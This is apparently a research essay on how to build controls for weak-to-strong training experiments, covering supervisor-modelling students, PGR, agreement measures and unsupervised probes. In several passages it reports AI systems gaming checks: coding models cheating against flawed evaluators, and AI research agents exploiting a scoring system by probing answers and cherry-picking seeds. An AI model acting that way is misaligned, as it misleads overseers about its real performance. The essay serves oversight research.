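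Neither the ceiling model nor any of these students has had to follow intent despite systematic errors in its labels. Harris and colleagues' successful runs come closer, since accepting wrong answers had often earned more reward during their training. Six of the nine runs learned to follow the label. Those six accepted only about 8% of wrong answers when the prompt described a strict evaluator, assuming the other three accepted them about as often as the untreated models did. The six would make a more demanding negative control than a student that has seen only correct labels.

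### Who wrote the correct labels?

A student trained on correct labels could still be modelling whoever wrote them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model that learns to judge whether code is correct. A human engineer labels every training example correctly, but the model later has to judge code with bugs too subtle for her to notice. A model that judges the code and a model that predicts the engineer's labels would give the same answers throughout training but different answers on the new code.

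The model that predicts the engineer is a human simulator. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method with no preference among equally capable models may produce such a simulator if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. The theorem gives no probability, so it doesn't show that simulators are common.

It also requires the evaluator's mistakes to lie outside the training data, but researchers can often avoid this when building a reference student. They can train the student on large sums labeled by a computer and then test it on large sums. Even if the student has learned to predict the computer, it will give the intended answer on every divergence item, so for this test it is equivalent to a student that follows intent.

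A reference student's type holds only for a particular supervisor and range of items. For example, the student with computed labels is a sound negative control for the supervisor who gets leading digits wrong, but not for an experiment about mistakes in the computer program.

The objection has more force with human labels, but researchers can test it by planting bugs that the engineer would miss. Because they planted the bugs, they know the right answer without asking her. If the student flags the bugs, it is not simply predicting her verdicts. If it passes the code as correct, it may be predicting her verdicts, or it may have missed the bugs too.

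### A student that can't do the task

Tests need a third reference student that gets hard items wrong because it lacks the ability. Researchers can build one by training a smaller model on correct labels and confirming that it still fails on large sums. It should never see the supervisor's labels, so that if its errors resemble hers, the resemblance can't come from modelling her.

The resemblance can be close. The table below compares three students on large sums. The third can't add four-digit numbers and habitually rejects any sum that includes them.

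| Student | Shown 8,571 (correct) | Shown 9,571 (the supervisor's mistake) | Shown 8,471 (a different mistake) | Asked to work out 4,812 + 3,759 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models the supervisor | False | True | False | 9,571 |
| Follows intent | True | False | False | 8,571 |
| Can't add large numbers | False | False | False | Usually wrong, in no fixed way |

Suppose a test has 200 divergence items, and 180 of them are correct sums that the supervisor rejects. The student that can't add also rejects all 180, so it repeats 90% of her errors without modeling her. The other 20 items, where she accepts a wrong total, would distinguish it from a student that does model her, but they have little effect on the overall score. A test should include similar numbers of both kinds and score them separately.

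A student that guesses at random is harder to classify. On a test with 20 divergence items and a pass mark of 10, it would pass 59% of the time and be counted as modelling its supervisor the other 41%, purely by chance.

A true-or-false question has only one wrong answer. On a divergence item, the supervisor has already given that answer, so every mistake the student makes matches hers. If the student has to state the total instead, one that models the supervisor will write her total, 9,571, while one that can't add will rarely produce the same number. Researchers can then count only the errors that match hers exactly.

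Burns and colleagues found that smaller students agreed with the supervisor's mistakes more often, which could mean that they imitated more or that they found the items harder. The agreement rate alone can't distinguish these explanations. Because they turned all 22 of their language tasks into two-way choices, a student that gets one of these items wrong necessarily gives the supervisor's answer, so its agreement rate equals its error rate on those items. Comparing each student with a ceiling model of the same size, on the same items, would help to separate the two explanations.

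Friedl and colleagues make a similar distinction in defining a model that has learned the wrong goal. The model must pursue that goal capably in new conditions, so mere incompetence doesn't count. A supervisor-modelling student must therefore predict the supervisor's verdict wherever it can be predicted, including on hard items that she gets right.

Inability can also make supervisor-modelling look rarer than it is. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that every model it tested cheated less often on a harder set of coding problems than on an easier one, and attributes this to cheating also being harder to carry out on difficult problems. Similarly, a student might try to reproduce a supervisor's error but fail because the supervisor's reasoning is complicated. It would then give the right answer, or a different wrong one, and seem less inclined to model her than it is.

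### Checks before the blind test

Before using a supervisor-modelling student in the test, researchers have to confirm that it reproduces the supervisor's errors on items it has not seen. New sums are enough to check a student that follows a rule, but to check one that predicts verdicts, researchers need to hold back whole kinds of error, as Marks and colleagues did with their five biases.

They also need items on which the error should not appear, because a model can learn to always give the target answer. Wang and colleagues measure how often a model organism shows its behaviour with and without the intended trigger. They trained models to show demographic biases on medical questions, using 1,500 examples per bias in which the patient had the relevant feature and 500 in which the patient did not. They found that the second set helped the models confine the bias to patients with the feature.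 For the sums, the equivalent items are small sums and large sums that the supervisor judges correctly, and the student should get both kinds right.

This check has to cover each student individually. Harris and colleagues' method mostly worked in six of nine runs and failed in three, but an average over all nine would suggest that it works moderately well. Results also varied widely in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, where the cheating rate averaged 39.6% over eight runs, with a standard deviation of about 15 points.

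The check also has to score the answers the student gives in normal use. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) separates a coding model's ability to predict what a flawed evaluator will accept from its readiness to exploit that knowledge. Training models to follow instructions appeared to improve the prediction, while safety training could partly suppress the exploitation. A student that can describe the supervisor's mistakes when asked, but answers correctly, is following her intent, and researchers who tested only whether it could predict her would mislabel it.

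The next check is whether a supervisor-modelling student still knows the right answer. If finetuning has destroyed its ability to add, it resembles the third reference student, and a test that flags it may be detecting incompetence. The easiest method is to ask for the total instead of a verdict, perhaps, or to use a prompt that makes clear the supervisor is not involved. This works for students whose modelling depends on context. Harris and colleagues' student, for example, shows that it can judge additions whenever the prompt describes a strict evaluator.

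A student that has learned its error thoroughly may give the supervisor's answer no matter how people ask. Researchers can then briefly train a copy of it on a few correct large sums. If the student could add all along, the copy should recover quickly and get new sums right, while the student that can't add should improve much less after the same training. Without this comparison, researchers can't tell whether the extra training revealed an ability or taught one.

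Probes of the student's activations can supply further evidence. Burns and colleagues trained probes on correct labels for a set of language tasks. The probes averaged 72% accuracy on the original large model and 78% on a large model finetuned with a weak supervisor's labels. Finetuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. So training on partly wrong labels had made the task-relevant information in the activations easier to read. But a probe trained on correct labels may learn part of the task itself. For its accuracy to count as evidence about what the student knows, the probe should perform clearly worse on the student that can't add.

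Finally, the supervisor-modelling and intent-following students should be equally able in general. Otherwise a test might separate them by ability alone. Its miss rate would then look excellent, but it would miss a supervisor-modelling student that was good at everything else. Published model organisms seldom come with evidence of equal ability. Wang and colleagues reviewed 11 earlier projects and found that all had measured how often the intended behaviour appeared, but only four had fully measured general knowledge and none had fully measured the quality of ordinary conversation. Wang and colleagues credit *AuditBench* only with measuring the intended behaviour, which is a little harsh, since Sheshadri and colleagues also looked for unintended behaviours and for damage to instruction-following.

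The damage can be substantial. Wang and colleagues examined a set of published models that apply a hidden rule when deciding whether to buy a car. The models' conversation scores averaged 86% of the original model's, and one model trained only on "yes" and "no" answers gave no explanation when asked for its reasons. Among the medical models, those trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers kept more medical accuracy than those trained to copy biased answers. The difference was 10 to 17 points for each of the three biases, on a scale where the original model scores 100. In an intent experiment, a similar loss of accuracy would weaken the skill that divergence items test.

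Wang and colleagues suggest repairing some of the damage by averaging the trained model's weights with the original's:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{trained}}$$

A *q* of 1 gives the fully trained model, and a *q* of 0 gives the original. For one model with an age bias, the behaviour was as frequent at a *q* of 0.8 as at 1, but at 0.6 and below it was too rare for the model to qualify. Medical accuracy rose from 82% of the original's level towards 97% as *q* fell. Researchers who use this method have to repeat the earlier checks after averaging, because averaging can remove the supervisor-modelling as well as restore ability.

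Getting both students from one model may be simpler. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* trained a model so that cheating was concentrated in a removable part of the network. Removing that part cut the cheating rate on the coding problems from 39.6% to 9.9%, while the share of problems solved properly rose only from 27.2% to 31.3%. Harris and colleagues' method matches ability even more closely, since the same weights produce a strict student or an agreeable one depending on the evaluator in the prompt. But the prompt reveals the student's type, so testers who must not know the type could see only the answers.

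## How sensitive weak-to-strong training experiments are

Burns and colleagues introduced weak-to-strong training in a study whose largest student was GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced several times. Researchers still use the design, and the study's appendices describe several experiments that work as controls, although the study doesn't present them that way.

The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. On 22 language tasks, the largest student recovered a median of about 25% of the performance gap when the smallest supervisor labelled its data. On chess puzzles, the PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when student and supervisor were close in size. In reward modelling, where a model predicts which of two chatbot answers people will prefer, the PGR was usually about 10% and almost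 never above 20%.

A change to the training objective, the "confidence loss", raised the 25% on language tasks to nearly 80%. It rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradict the supervisor's labels. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment on open models, points out that the simplest version amounts to training on a blend of two labels:

$$\text{target} = (1-\alpha)\cdot\text{supervisor's label} + \alpha\cdot\text{student's current verdict}$$

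Suppose the supervisor gives "true" a probability of 0.7, the student currently answers "false" (0), and *α* is 0.5. The target is then 0.35, which favours "false", so the student's answer overrides the supervisor's. The formula doesn't ensure that the student's answer is the intended one.

A student with a PGR of 80% may still be modelling its supervisor some of the time. Suppose the ceiling model is right wherever the supervisor is, and the student differs from the ceiling model only by copying some of the supervisor's errors that the ceiling model avoids. If the student copies a share *λ* of those errors, its PGR is 1 − *λ*. A PGR of 80% could therefore mean that the student models its supervisor on one in five of the items that the supervisor gets wrong and the ceiling model gets right. It could also mean that the student never models its supervisor and finds one in five of those items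 too hard.

### Putting the supervisor's answer in the prompt

Burns and colleagues suspected that their students had difficulty imitating small models, so they also ran an experiment that made imitation trivial. They added the supervisor's verdict to every prompt, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student still trained on the supervisor's labels, so it could match them perfectly by repeating the verdict.

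| Training method | PGR on the original tasks | PGR with the supervisor's verdict in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's labels only | about 0.2 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |
| With the confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 ± 0.108 |

These students are the closest the study comes to a positive control, and their PGR fell to almost zero. This result is partly arithmetic, because a student that repeats all of its supervisor's answers has the same accuracy as the supervisor and so a PGR of zero. No experiment is needed to show that PGR detects complete copying.

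The experiment does show that ordinary finetuning can produce copying in models that are able to do better, since the same kind of student recovered a fifth of the gap when the prompt didn't contain the verdict. The confidence loss helped on several tasks but gave little protection on most, probably because it relies on the student's own predictions differing from the supervisor's. Once the student has learned to repeat the verdict, both labels in the blend are the supervisor's, and the loss no longer pulls the student away from them.

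A student can have a PGR of zero without copying its supervisor. If the supervisor gets 60 of 100 items right, a student that gets 45 of those 60 right and 15 of the other 40 also has a PGR of zero, though it has corrected 15 of the supervisor's errors and made 15 new ones. Copying is a much more plausible explanation here, because the average PGR was so close to zero and the prompt offered such an easy shortcut.

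The larger limitation is that all these students model their supervisor in the same, very obvious way. Their results don't show what PGR a student would get if it followed an error rule, predicted verdicts it couldn't see, or modelled the supervisor only where nobody could check. PGR could detect every student that copies a visible verdict and still miss every student that models the supervisor selectively.

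### Errors that a student can reproduce

In another appendix experiment by Burns and colleagues, the student could certainly imitate its supervisor. They represented each question in SciQ, a set of science questions, as a long list of numbers taken from a mid-sized model's activations. The supervisor was a linear probe that could use only the first *k* numbers, and the student was a probe that could use all of them. The student could reproduce any such supervisor exactly by giving the extra numbers a weight of zero. The researchers trained the supervisors on 10,000 questions and had them label another 13,000 for the students.

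The students hardly improved on their supervisors. They agreed with the supervisors far more often than the supervisors were right, so they had learned many of their errors. Agreement was still below 100%, probably because the training data was finite and training mildly penalized large weights.

Burns and colleagues then replaced the supervisors' errors with random ones by reversing correct labels until the set was as inaccurate as before. The students now became much more accurate than their labels, because random errors contain no pattern to learn.

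A third version added random errors to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 numbers. The students ended up about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the errors were added. They had filtered out the random errors and, it seems, kept the supervisor's systematic mistakes.

This mixture can inflate PGR. Suppose a supervisor's considered judgement is right 75% of the time, but she accidentally flips one label in five. Her labels are then right 65% of the time (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2). If the ceiling is 85%, a student that reproduces her considered judgement perfectly, including all its errors, has a PGR of (75 − 65) / (85 − 65), or 0.5. In an ordinary experiment this would count as substantial weak-to-strong generalization. The numbers are invented, but the problem is realistic because human labels usually contain both careless slips and real misunderstandings. Experimenters could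 avoid it by having the supervisor label some items several times and comparing the student with her most common answer.

The study also varied the pattern of errors on its language tasks while keeping the error rate the same. One set of labels came from a real weak model. For the other five, Burns and colleagues reversed correct labels according to a rule:

- at random;
- on the longest prompts;
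- on the shortest prompts;
- on the items where the ceiling model was least confident;
- on the items where the ceiling model was most confidently right.

PGR varied enormously between these sets, even though their labels were equally accurate. Training also progressed differently. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training instead of starting to learn the errors.

A mathematical result in *Accuracy Is Not Value* helps to explain why the error rate is so uninformative. Linear students with unlimited data inherit whatever part of a supervisor's error they can represent and filter out the rest. In one example, the weak supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in both scenarios, but the student's error is 3 when its representation excludes the largest component of their error and 6 when it includes that component. So supervisors with the same average error can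 produce a student that does better than them or one that does worse. Finetuned language models aren't linear students, but the SciQ probes nearly are, and their results fit this pattern.

A PGR measured with one supervisor is therefore a poor predictor of the PGR with another supervisor of the same accuracy. Harris and colleagues make a related point that a mistake in human feedback, such as rewarding flattery, is simple and affects many labels, so learning it greatly lowers the training loss. Small models' mistakes may be harder to learn. The students trained on the longest-prompt rule are closer to the flattery example, which would make them useful as reference students.

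### Agreement with the supervisor's errors

Agreement measures imitation more directly than PGR does. On true-or-false tasks, two published averages are enough to work out how many of the supervisor's errors a student repeats. Where the supervisor is right, agreeing with her and being right are the same thing. Where she is wrong, a student can do only one or the other. The share of her errors that it repeats is therefore

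$$r = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{agreement} - \text{student accuracy}}{2\,(1 - \text{supervisor accuracy})}$$

In the first example of PGR, two students both scored 70% after training with a supervisor who scored 60%. They agreed with her on 90% and 66% of answers, so by the formula they repeated 75% and 45% of her errors, or 30 and 18 out of 40.

In the main experiments, agreement was consistently high and often well above the supervisor's accuracy. Burns and colleagues take this as a sign that students were imitating some of her errors. Agreement above her accuracy does show that students repeated some errors, but they may still have corrected most of them. The student with 66% agreement, for example, corrects more than half of the supervisor's mistakes, even though its agreement is above her 60% accuracy.

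Some agreement is also due to chance. Two models that scored 60% and 70% and made their mistakes independently would agree on 54% of true-or-false items (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3). Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure of similarity that corrects for this. For simple true-or-false verdicts, it becomes

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

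The two students score about 0.78 and 0.26, where 0 is what independent models would get and 1 is complete agreement.

A high score still doesn't prove that one model has learned from the other. Goel and colleagues found that the mistakes of leading language models become more alike as the models become more capable, so a student might repeat a supervisor's error because it would have made the same mistake anyway. A ceiling model of the same size is therefore a better baseline than assuming that the two models' errors are independent.

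The chess results are more informative than the language tasks because a position usually allows many wrong moves, so matching errors are less likely to be accidental. Burns and colleagues report that the high agreement also held for chess. Whenever agreement exceeds the supervisor's accuracy, the student must have chosen the supervisor's exact wrong move in some positions. Even this isn't conclusive, because almost everyone is tempted by some wrong moves. A ceiling model would again show how many matches to expect without imitation.

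The confidence loss reduced agreement on language tasks, mainly on items the supervisor got wrong. In a few of the cases where it worked best, agreement fell below the student's own accuracy. By the formula above, those students repeated fewer than half of the supervisor's errors. This is better evidence of intent-following than a high PGR alone, but it is an average over all the errors, so a selective student could also produce it.

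### Why larger students copied less

Burns and colleagues found that larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did. The trend held both when they counted matching answers and when they measured how much probability the students gave to the supervisor's answers.

The larger students may have understood the task better, or they may have been bad at imitating small models. Burns and colleagues take the second possibility seriously, citing earlier research on distillation, in which one model trains on another's outputs. Students in that research had surprising difficulty matching their teachers, even with enough capacity.

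Another experiment shows why a fall in agreement is hard to interpret. When Burns and colleagues added random noise to the weak labels, students matched the original labels less well, especially early in training, but didn't end up more accurate.

Burns and colleagues warn that poor imitation may have inflated their results. Their warning reflects a conjecture that, of two students equally good at the task, the better imitator would generalize less well from weak labels. The experiment with verdicts in the prompt is consistent with this, but it made imitation easier by giving students the verdicts rather than by making them better at working the verdicts out.

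This leaves the sensitivity of the main experiments unknown, because they may have contained few students, or none, that could model their supervisor well. If there were none, researchers couldn't estimate the miss rate even from perfect results, just as they couldn't estimate a virus test's miss rate by testing only people without the virus.

The students may also have found the intended answers unusually easy to produce, because their pretraining text included human discussions of similar questions. Burns and colleagues tested this second concern by using AlexNet, an old image classifier, to supervise probes on two newer vision models that had never trained on class labels. The PGRs were 58% and 42%, so students can exceed their supervisor without having seen people do the task, at least in image classification. The test doesn't address imitation, since the vision models had no more practice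 at predicting AlexNet than GPT-4 had at predicting small language models.

### Whether a wide enough gap produces mimicry

There is a simple argument that the trend must eventually reverse. A student that models the supervisor predicts the supervisor's labels better than one that gives the correct answers, because it also predicts the supervisor's mistakes. A small student may lack the capacity to do this, but a capable enough one will have it. Training rewards accurate prediction of the labels, so at some point the student should learn to mimic the supervisor.

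The trend on language tasks is the opposite across a very wide range of model sizes. This isn't a refutation, because a student can have the capacity to represent its supervisor without learning to do so during short finetuning. The SciQ students could represent their supervisors exactly and learned to do so easily. A large language model may be able to represent a smaller one in principle but still need far more examples to learn how it behaves.

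Distillation results suggest that the amount of training data matters a great deal. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) trained students larger than their teacher on between 8 and 512 billion tokens (word fragments). The students beat the teacher only when data was limited. With enough data, their prediction error rose again until it matched the teacher's. The paper's explanation is that a larger student can represent the teacher's behaviour and will reproduce it everywhere once it has seen enough examples.

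Burns and colleagues likewise write that, with unlimited data, their method of simply fitting the weak labels should lead to perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. The late fall in accuracy among students much larger than their supervisor is a sign of this imitation, and it began within a single pass through the data. Using correct labels to stop each run at its best point would have raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points on reward modelling and 15 on language tasks. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also concludes, from theory and experiments, that a strong student should avoid excessive training on weak labels.

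A larger gap therefore seems to reduce copying early in training, because the student starts with more knowledge of the task, but also to give the student more capacity to learn the supervisor's errors later. The evidence for mimicry with abundant data is fairly strong, but there is much weaker evidence that a wider gap alone produces it when the amount of data is held fixed.

The best candidate is chess, where the PGR fell as students grew larger under the same supervisor. Burns and colleagues improved the results by having the small supervisor train a slightly larger model, which then labelled data for the next one. The final students improved steadily with size instead of levelling off. Mimicry could explain the fall in PGR, but the PGR would also drop if the largest models' extra chess ability was harder to bring out with poor labels. Counting how often each student repeated the supervisor's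 exact wrong moves, and comparing that count with a ceiling model's, would help distinguish the two explanations.

How well a student imitates its supervisor may depend more on its familiarity with the supervisor than on its size. A student only slightly more capable than its supervisor could imitate it well after being trained on thousands of its answers. Researchers could test this by training students of the same size on different amounts of a small model's writing before the weak-to-strong step, then giving each student the same number of labels. If the most familiar students repeated more of the supervisor's errors, they would be useful positive controls, and the original results would look less reassuring.

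### What later studies add

A search for weak-to-strong studies from 2025 and 2026 found none that built both students that model their supervisor and students that follow intent, and reported how many of them the test misclassified. Several studies still help with parts of the problem.

EleutherAI showed that the basic effect doesn't depend on OpenAI's models. It used Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B on 25 datasets. On four of these, the supervisor, student and ceiling were all nearly perfect. PGR was positive on all of the other 21. The confidence loss beat ordinary training on 16 of those 21, but the evidence for it was weak because the average gain wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.135). This doesn't contradict the original study, in which the confidence loss helped most when the gap between supervisor and student was much wider.

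We can learn little about sensitivity from these results. They rule out complete imitation on the 21 datasets, since a perfect imitator would have a PGR of zero, but the replication includes no agreement figures showing which errors the students kept. EleutherAI similarly concludes from the variation between datasets that even if a model happens to generalize well, somebody has to verify it with a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision.

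Goel and colleagues found that, across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, students improved more on tasks where they differed more from their supervisor. The researchers attribute this to complementary knowledge, meaning that each model has knowledge the other lacks. If the reference students used as controls resemble their supervisor more than the student under study does, a difference in PGR may therefore reflect the models' prior knowledge rather than whether they learned to imitate the supervisor.

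It also makes the ceiling harder to interpret, because the ceiling model learns from correct labels but may still lack some of the supervisor's knowledge. Goel and colleagues conclude that the true ceiling could be higher than earlier estimates if students made better use of their supervisors' knowledge. A student can therefore be right to follow its supervisor even where the ceiling model disagrees, so a test should count agreement with the supervisor against a student only where the supervisor is known to be wrong.

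A low PGR can have causes other than imitation. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes experiments on hundreds of checkpoints, copies of language models saved at different stages of pretraining. Students began to outperform their supervisors only after enough pretraining, and the change was fairly abrupt. A student from an early checkpoint would have a low PGR because it hadn't yet learned what it needed, so a test that treated every low PGR as supervisor-modelling would misclassify it. A weak grasp of the task probably also explains some of the missing performance in the 2023 reward-modelling results, because Burns and colleagues raised the PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points by first training the student on the text of the conversations, without any preference labels.

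Other researchers try to keep the supervisor's errors out of the training data. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a method that learns to predict which weak labels are correct. EleutherAI tried a simpler version that discarded the labels, usually 10% of the data, that differed most from the predictions of a probe on the student's activations. This generally did worse than ordinary training. Any such filter leaves in the errors it can't detect, which may be fewer but harder for the student to recognise. To test whether a student trained on filtered data still models its supervisor, researchers would need to score those remaining kinds of error separately.

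PGR can be a poor measure of what a student has learned, as the highest recent result shows. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 work on training a 4-billion-parameter student with labels from a model an eighth of its size. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning existing methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days.

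Some of the agents' high scores on other datasets came from shortcuts. On maths problems, the agents noticed that the most common answer to each question was often correct. On coding problems, they grouped solutions by the model that had probably written them and worked out which groups contained more correct ones. A student that learned such a pattern would have a high PGR without modelling its supervisor or following her intent. Wen and colleagues had included a second set of test problems from different or harder sources, but methods that relied on these patterns did well on those too.

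The agents also exploited the scoring system. They could submit predictions as often as they liked, so they changed a single answer and checked whether the PGR rose, which revealed the correct label. In other cases they tried many random seeds and kept the best. When Wen and colleagues applied one of the agents' better methods to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from noise. The researchers suspect they failed to draw out the larger model's knowledge properly, and don't conclude that the method can't work at that scale.

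## How experiments without controls give false reassurance

An intent experiment can give false reassurance because its students could not imitate their supervisor, because an average hid a selective student like the one with a PGR of 0.89, or because a student recognised the test. It can also mislead in four other ways, and a suitable control would detect each of them.

| Problem | Why the result looks good | Control |
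|---|---|---|
| The test items contain nothing more tempting than the truth | A student that follows whatever stands out will follow the truth | Add the supervisor's opinion to the items and test a student known to follow it |
| The gain over the supervisor has another cause | Researchers take any gain as a sign of intent-following | Measure the gain of a supervisor-modelling student with the same prior knowledge and training settings |
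| Both types of student meet the criterion | Consistent or confident answers pass for correct ones | Score both reference students on the criterion |
| The answer key or judge shares the supervisor's errors | Her errors count as correct answers | Have the judge mark both reference students on items with computed answers |

### Test items with nothing to distract the student

A student that follows whatever stands out most in its input will pass when that happens to be the correct answer. It will fail only when the test items contain something that stands out more, such as the supervisor's opinion.

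*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) found this problem in methods that try to discover what a language model knows without using labels. One of them, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a probe to give confident and opposite verdicts on a statement and its negation. The researchers used CCS and two simpler methods to classify film reviews as positive or negative. All three did well on ordinary reviews. When the researchers ended each prompt with a random word, either "Banana" or "Shed", accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing. The simpler methods mostly sorted the prompts by the random word, and many of the CCS probes did so perfectly.

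Next, the researchers added the opinion of a character called Alice. The prompt described her as an expert whose answers everyone copies. Her opinions were random, but the probes predicted them instead of classifying the reviews.

In a third experiment, the probes could predict Alice's opinion only by picking up a pattern in her earlier answers. The prompt showed her classifying texts by topic. She classified them all correctly except those about companies, which she got wrong because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given, although they did well on other topics. The probes differed only in their random starting values, so a researcher who trained just one could easily have got one that looked sound.

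It isn't clear that these probes were tracking Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that when the prompt stated her opinion, a probe could have got the same result by detecting whether the two uses of "positive" or "negative" matched. A test on ordinary reviews would not have revealed that a probe was doing either of these things.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of methods on more realistic data. Some methods prompted the model directly or showed it examples it had labelled in earlier rounds. Others trained probes, using CCS, principal component analysis (PCA, which finds the direction in which activations vary most) or an easy set of labelled number comparisons. Most tests used Llama 3.1 8B, and some used Llama 3.1 70B.

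In one test, the model saw a school maths problem from the GSM8K benchmark with two solutions and had to pick the correct one. The researchers chose one of the solutions at random and made it stand out in one of three ways:

- The prompt mentioned that a professor had given the same answer. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy.
- The solution had extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their normal accuracy.
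- The solution was in the past or future tense. Most methods stayed within 2 points.

A loss of 10 points can hide a lot of deference, because a professor who picks at random between two solutions is right half the time. Suppose a method normally gets 85% of items right but adopts the professor's answer on a share *s* of them. Its accuracy is then

$$0.85\,(1-s) + 0.5\,s$$

which falls to 75% when *s* is about 29%. Scoring only the items where the professor is wrong would make the deference easier to see, since accuracy on those would be about 61%.

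Canavan and colleagues also used datasets in which two natural features compete. One was LIAR, a collection of statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched the political labels better than the factual ones. When it asked whether the statement was factually correct, the answers still matched the political labels better, except for those from ensembles of PCA probes. Civil Comments, a set of comments from news sites, gave a similar result. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, the answers from every method except prompting with self-labelled examples matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better.

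The researchers tried training a probe on both the CCS objective and the easy number comparisons. They also tried combining 128 or 256 probes, either after flipping those that mostly disagreed with the rest or by giving more weight to those that did well on the easy comparisons. These methods sometimes beat the others, as the PCA ensembles did on LIAR, but neither remedy worked reliably.

Two further tests changed the mix of items. In the first, the methods had to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones after training on data that was at least 99% safe. The probe trained on number comparisons reached an AUROC of 0.87 with the 70B model but only 0.67 with the 8B model, and no other method exceeded 0.75 with either. The second test mixed maths problems with political opinions that have no correct answer, and every method was about as confident about the opinions as about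 the maths. Intent experiments could have both problems, because a supervisor's errors may be rare and some items may be too hard for the student.

Canavan and colleagues show that good results on standard benchmarks are weak evidence that a method finds the truth when something else stands out. They also warn that such failures can go unnoticed, since people would use these methods mainly where they have no correct labels to check against. They didn't test finetuning or weak-to-strong training, so their results don't show how often a student trained on a supervisor's labels would be distracted in this way.

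To control for this, experimenters can add the supervisor's opinion to test items at random and include a student known to follow such opinions. That student should fail the test. Planting a distraction and checking whether accuracy falls isn't enough, as the results for tense show. If the planted feature had little influence on any method, accuracy would stay the same and the students would seem to resist distraction.

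### Gains with another cause

*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) proves that a student can outperform its teacher in linear regression, where neither has any intent. A student that outperforms its supervisor has therefore not necessarily worked out what the supervisor meant, though it may seem to have.

The teacher estimates a set of weights from noisy examples using ridge regression, which fits the data while penalising large weights. The student does the same with new examples that the teacher has labelled. A teacher whose penalty is too small fits some of the noise, and its weights are too large overall. A student with a suitable penalty learns smaller weights, which removes part of the error.

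For example, suppose the teacher estimates 500 weights from 2,000 examples, as in one of Moniri and Hassani's simulations, but uses no penalty. Suppose also that the student has unlimited examples labelled by the teacher. If it keeps a fraction *c* of each of the teacher's weights, its squared error, beyond the noise that no model could predict, is approximately

$$E(c) = (1-c)^2 + \frac{c^2}{3}$$

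The teacher's error is 0.33, the value at *c* = 1, and the student's error at *c* = 0.75 is 0.25. A model trained on unlimited correct data would have zero error, so the student has recovered a quarter of the gap, even though it is only a scaled-down copy of its teacher. If the task were to say whether each value is positive or negative, student and teacher would give identical answers and the PGR would be zero.

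This gain is possible only if the teacher's penalty is below the optimum. Moniri and Hassani describe two other mechanisms that don't depend on a badly tuned teacher. A student can beat even an optimally tuned teacher if the student's penalty suits the task better, for instance because of what it learned in pretraining. A student can also learn an easy part of the task from the teacher and combine it with a hard part that it already knows. Their example is conversation in an unfamiliar language, where the teacher supplies vocabulary and grammar and the student already knows how to reason. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) shows that gains can occur even when teacher and student have the same features and training rule, with no penalty, and differ only in the data they see.

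These are highly simplified models, so we can't infer from them what causes the gains in language models. The complementary knowledge that Goel and colleagues describe is one possible cause. In their weak-to-strong experiments, the correlation between a student's similarity to its supervisor and the student's gain was −0.85, but only −0.35 after adjusting for their difference in accuracy. They acknowledge they haven't established causation.

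On average, the students in these experiments scored 75.1% before weak-to-strong training and 82.5% afterwards. The supervisors scored 79.2% and the ceiling models 86.3%. On items that the supervisor got wrong and the ceiling model got right, the trained students were correct 71.9% of the time. Goel and colleagues attribute this to elicitation, meaning that training brought out knowledge the student already had. But the students already averaged 75.1% before training, so they may have got many of these items right then and kept their answers. Goel and colleagues also observe that on new items the trained students tended to answer as they would have before training. A student that keeps its old answers can avoid copying the supervisor's errors without necessarily having learned to follow the supervisor's intent.

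Experimenters should therefore record the student's answers before training and compare them with its answers to the same items afterwards. They should also measure the gain of a reference student that models its supervisor and has the same prior knowledge and training settings. If the reference student gains as much as the student under study, as the scaled-down copy might, the gain is not evidence that the student under study follows intent.

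### Criteria that both students meet

When nobody can supply correct answers, researchers sometimes check whether a model's answers are consistent or confident instead. CCS uses both criteria. For each question, it tries to minimise

$$\left[p^+ - (1-p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

where *p*⁺ is the probability that a statement is true and *p*⁻ is the probability that its negation is true. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when the probe confidently rejects at least one of the two.

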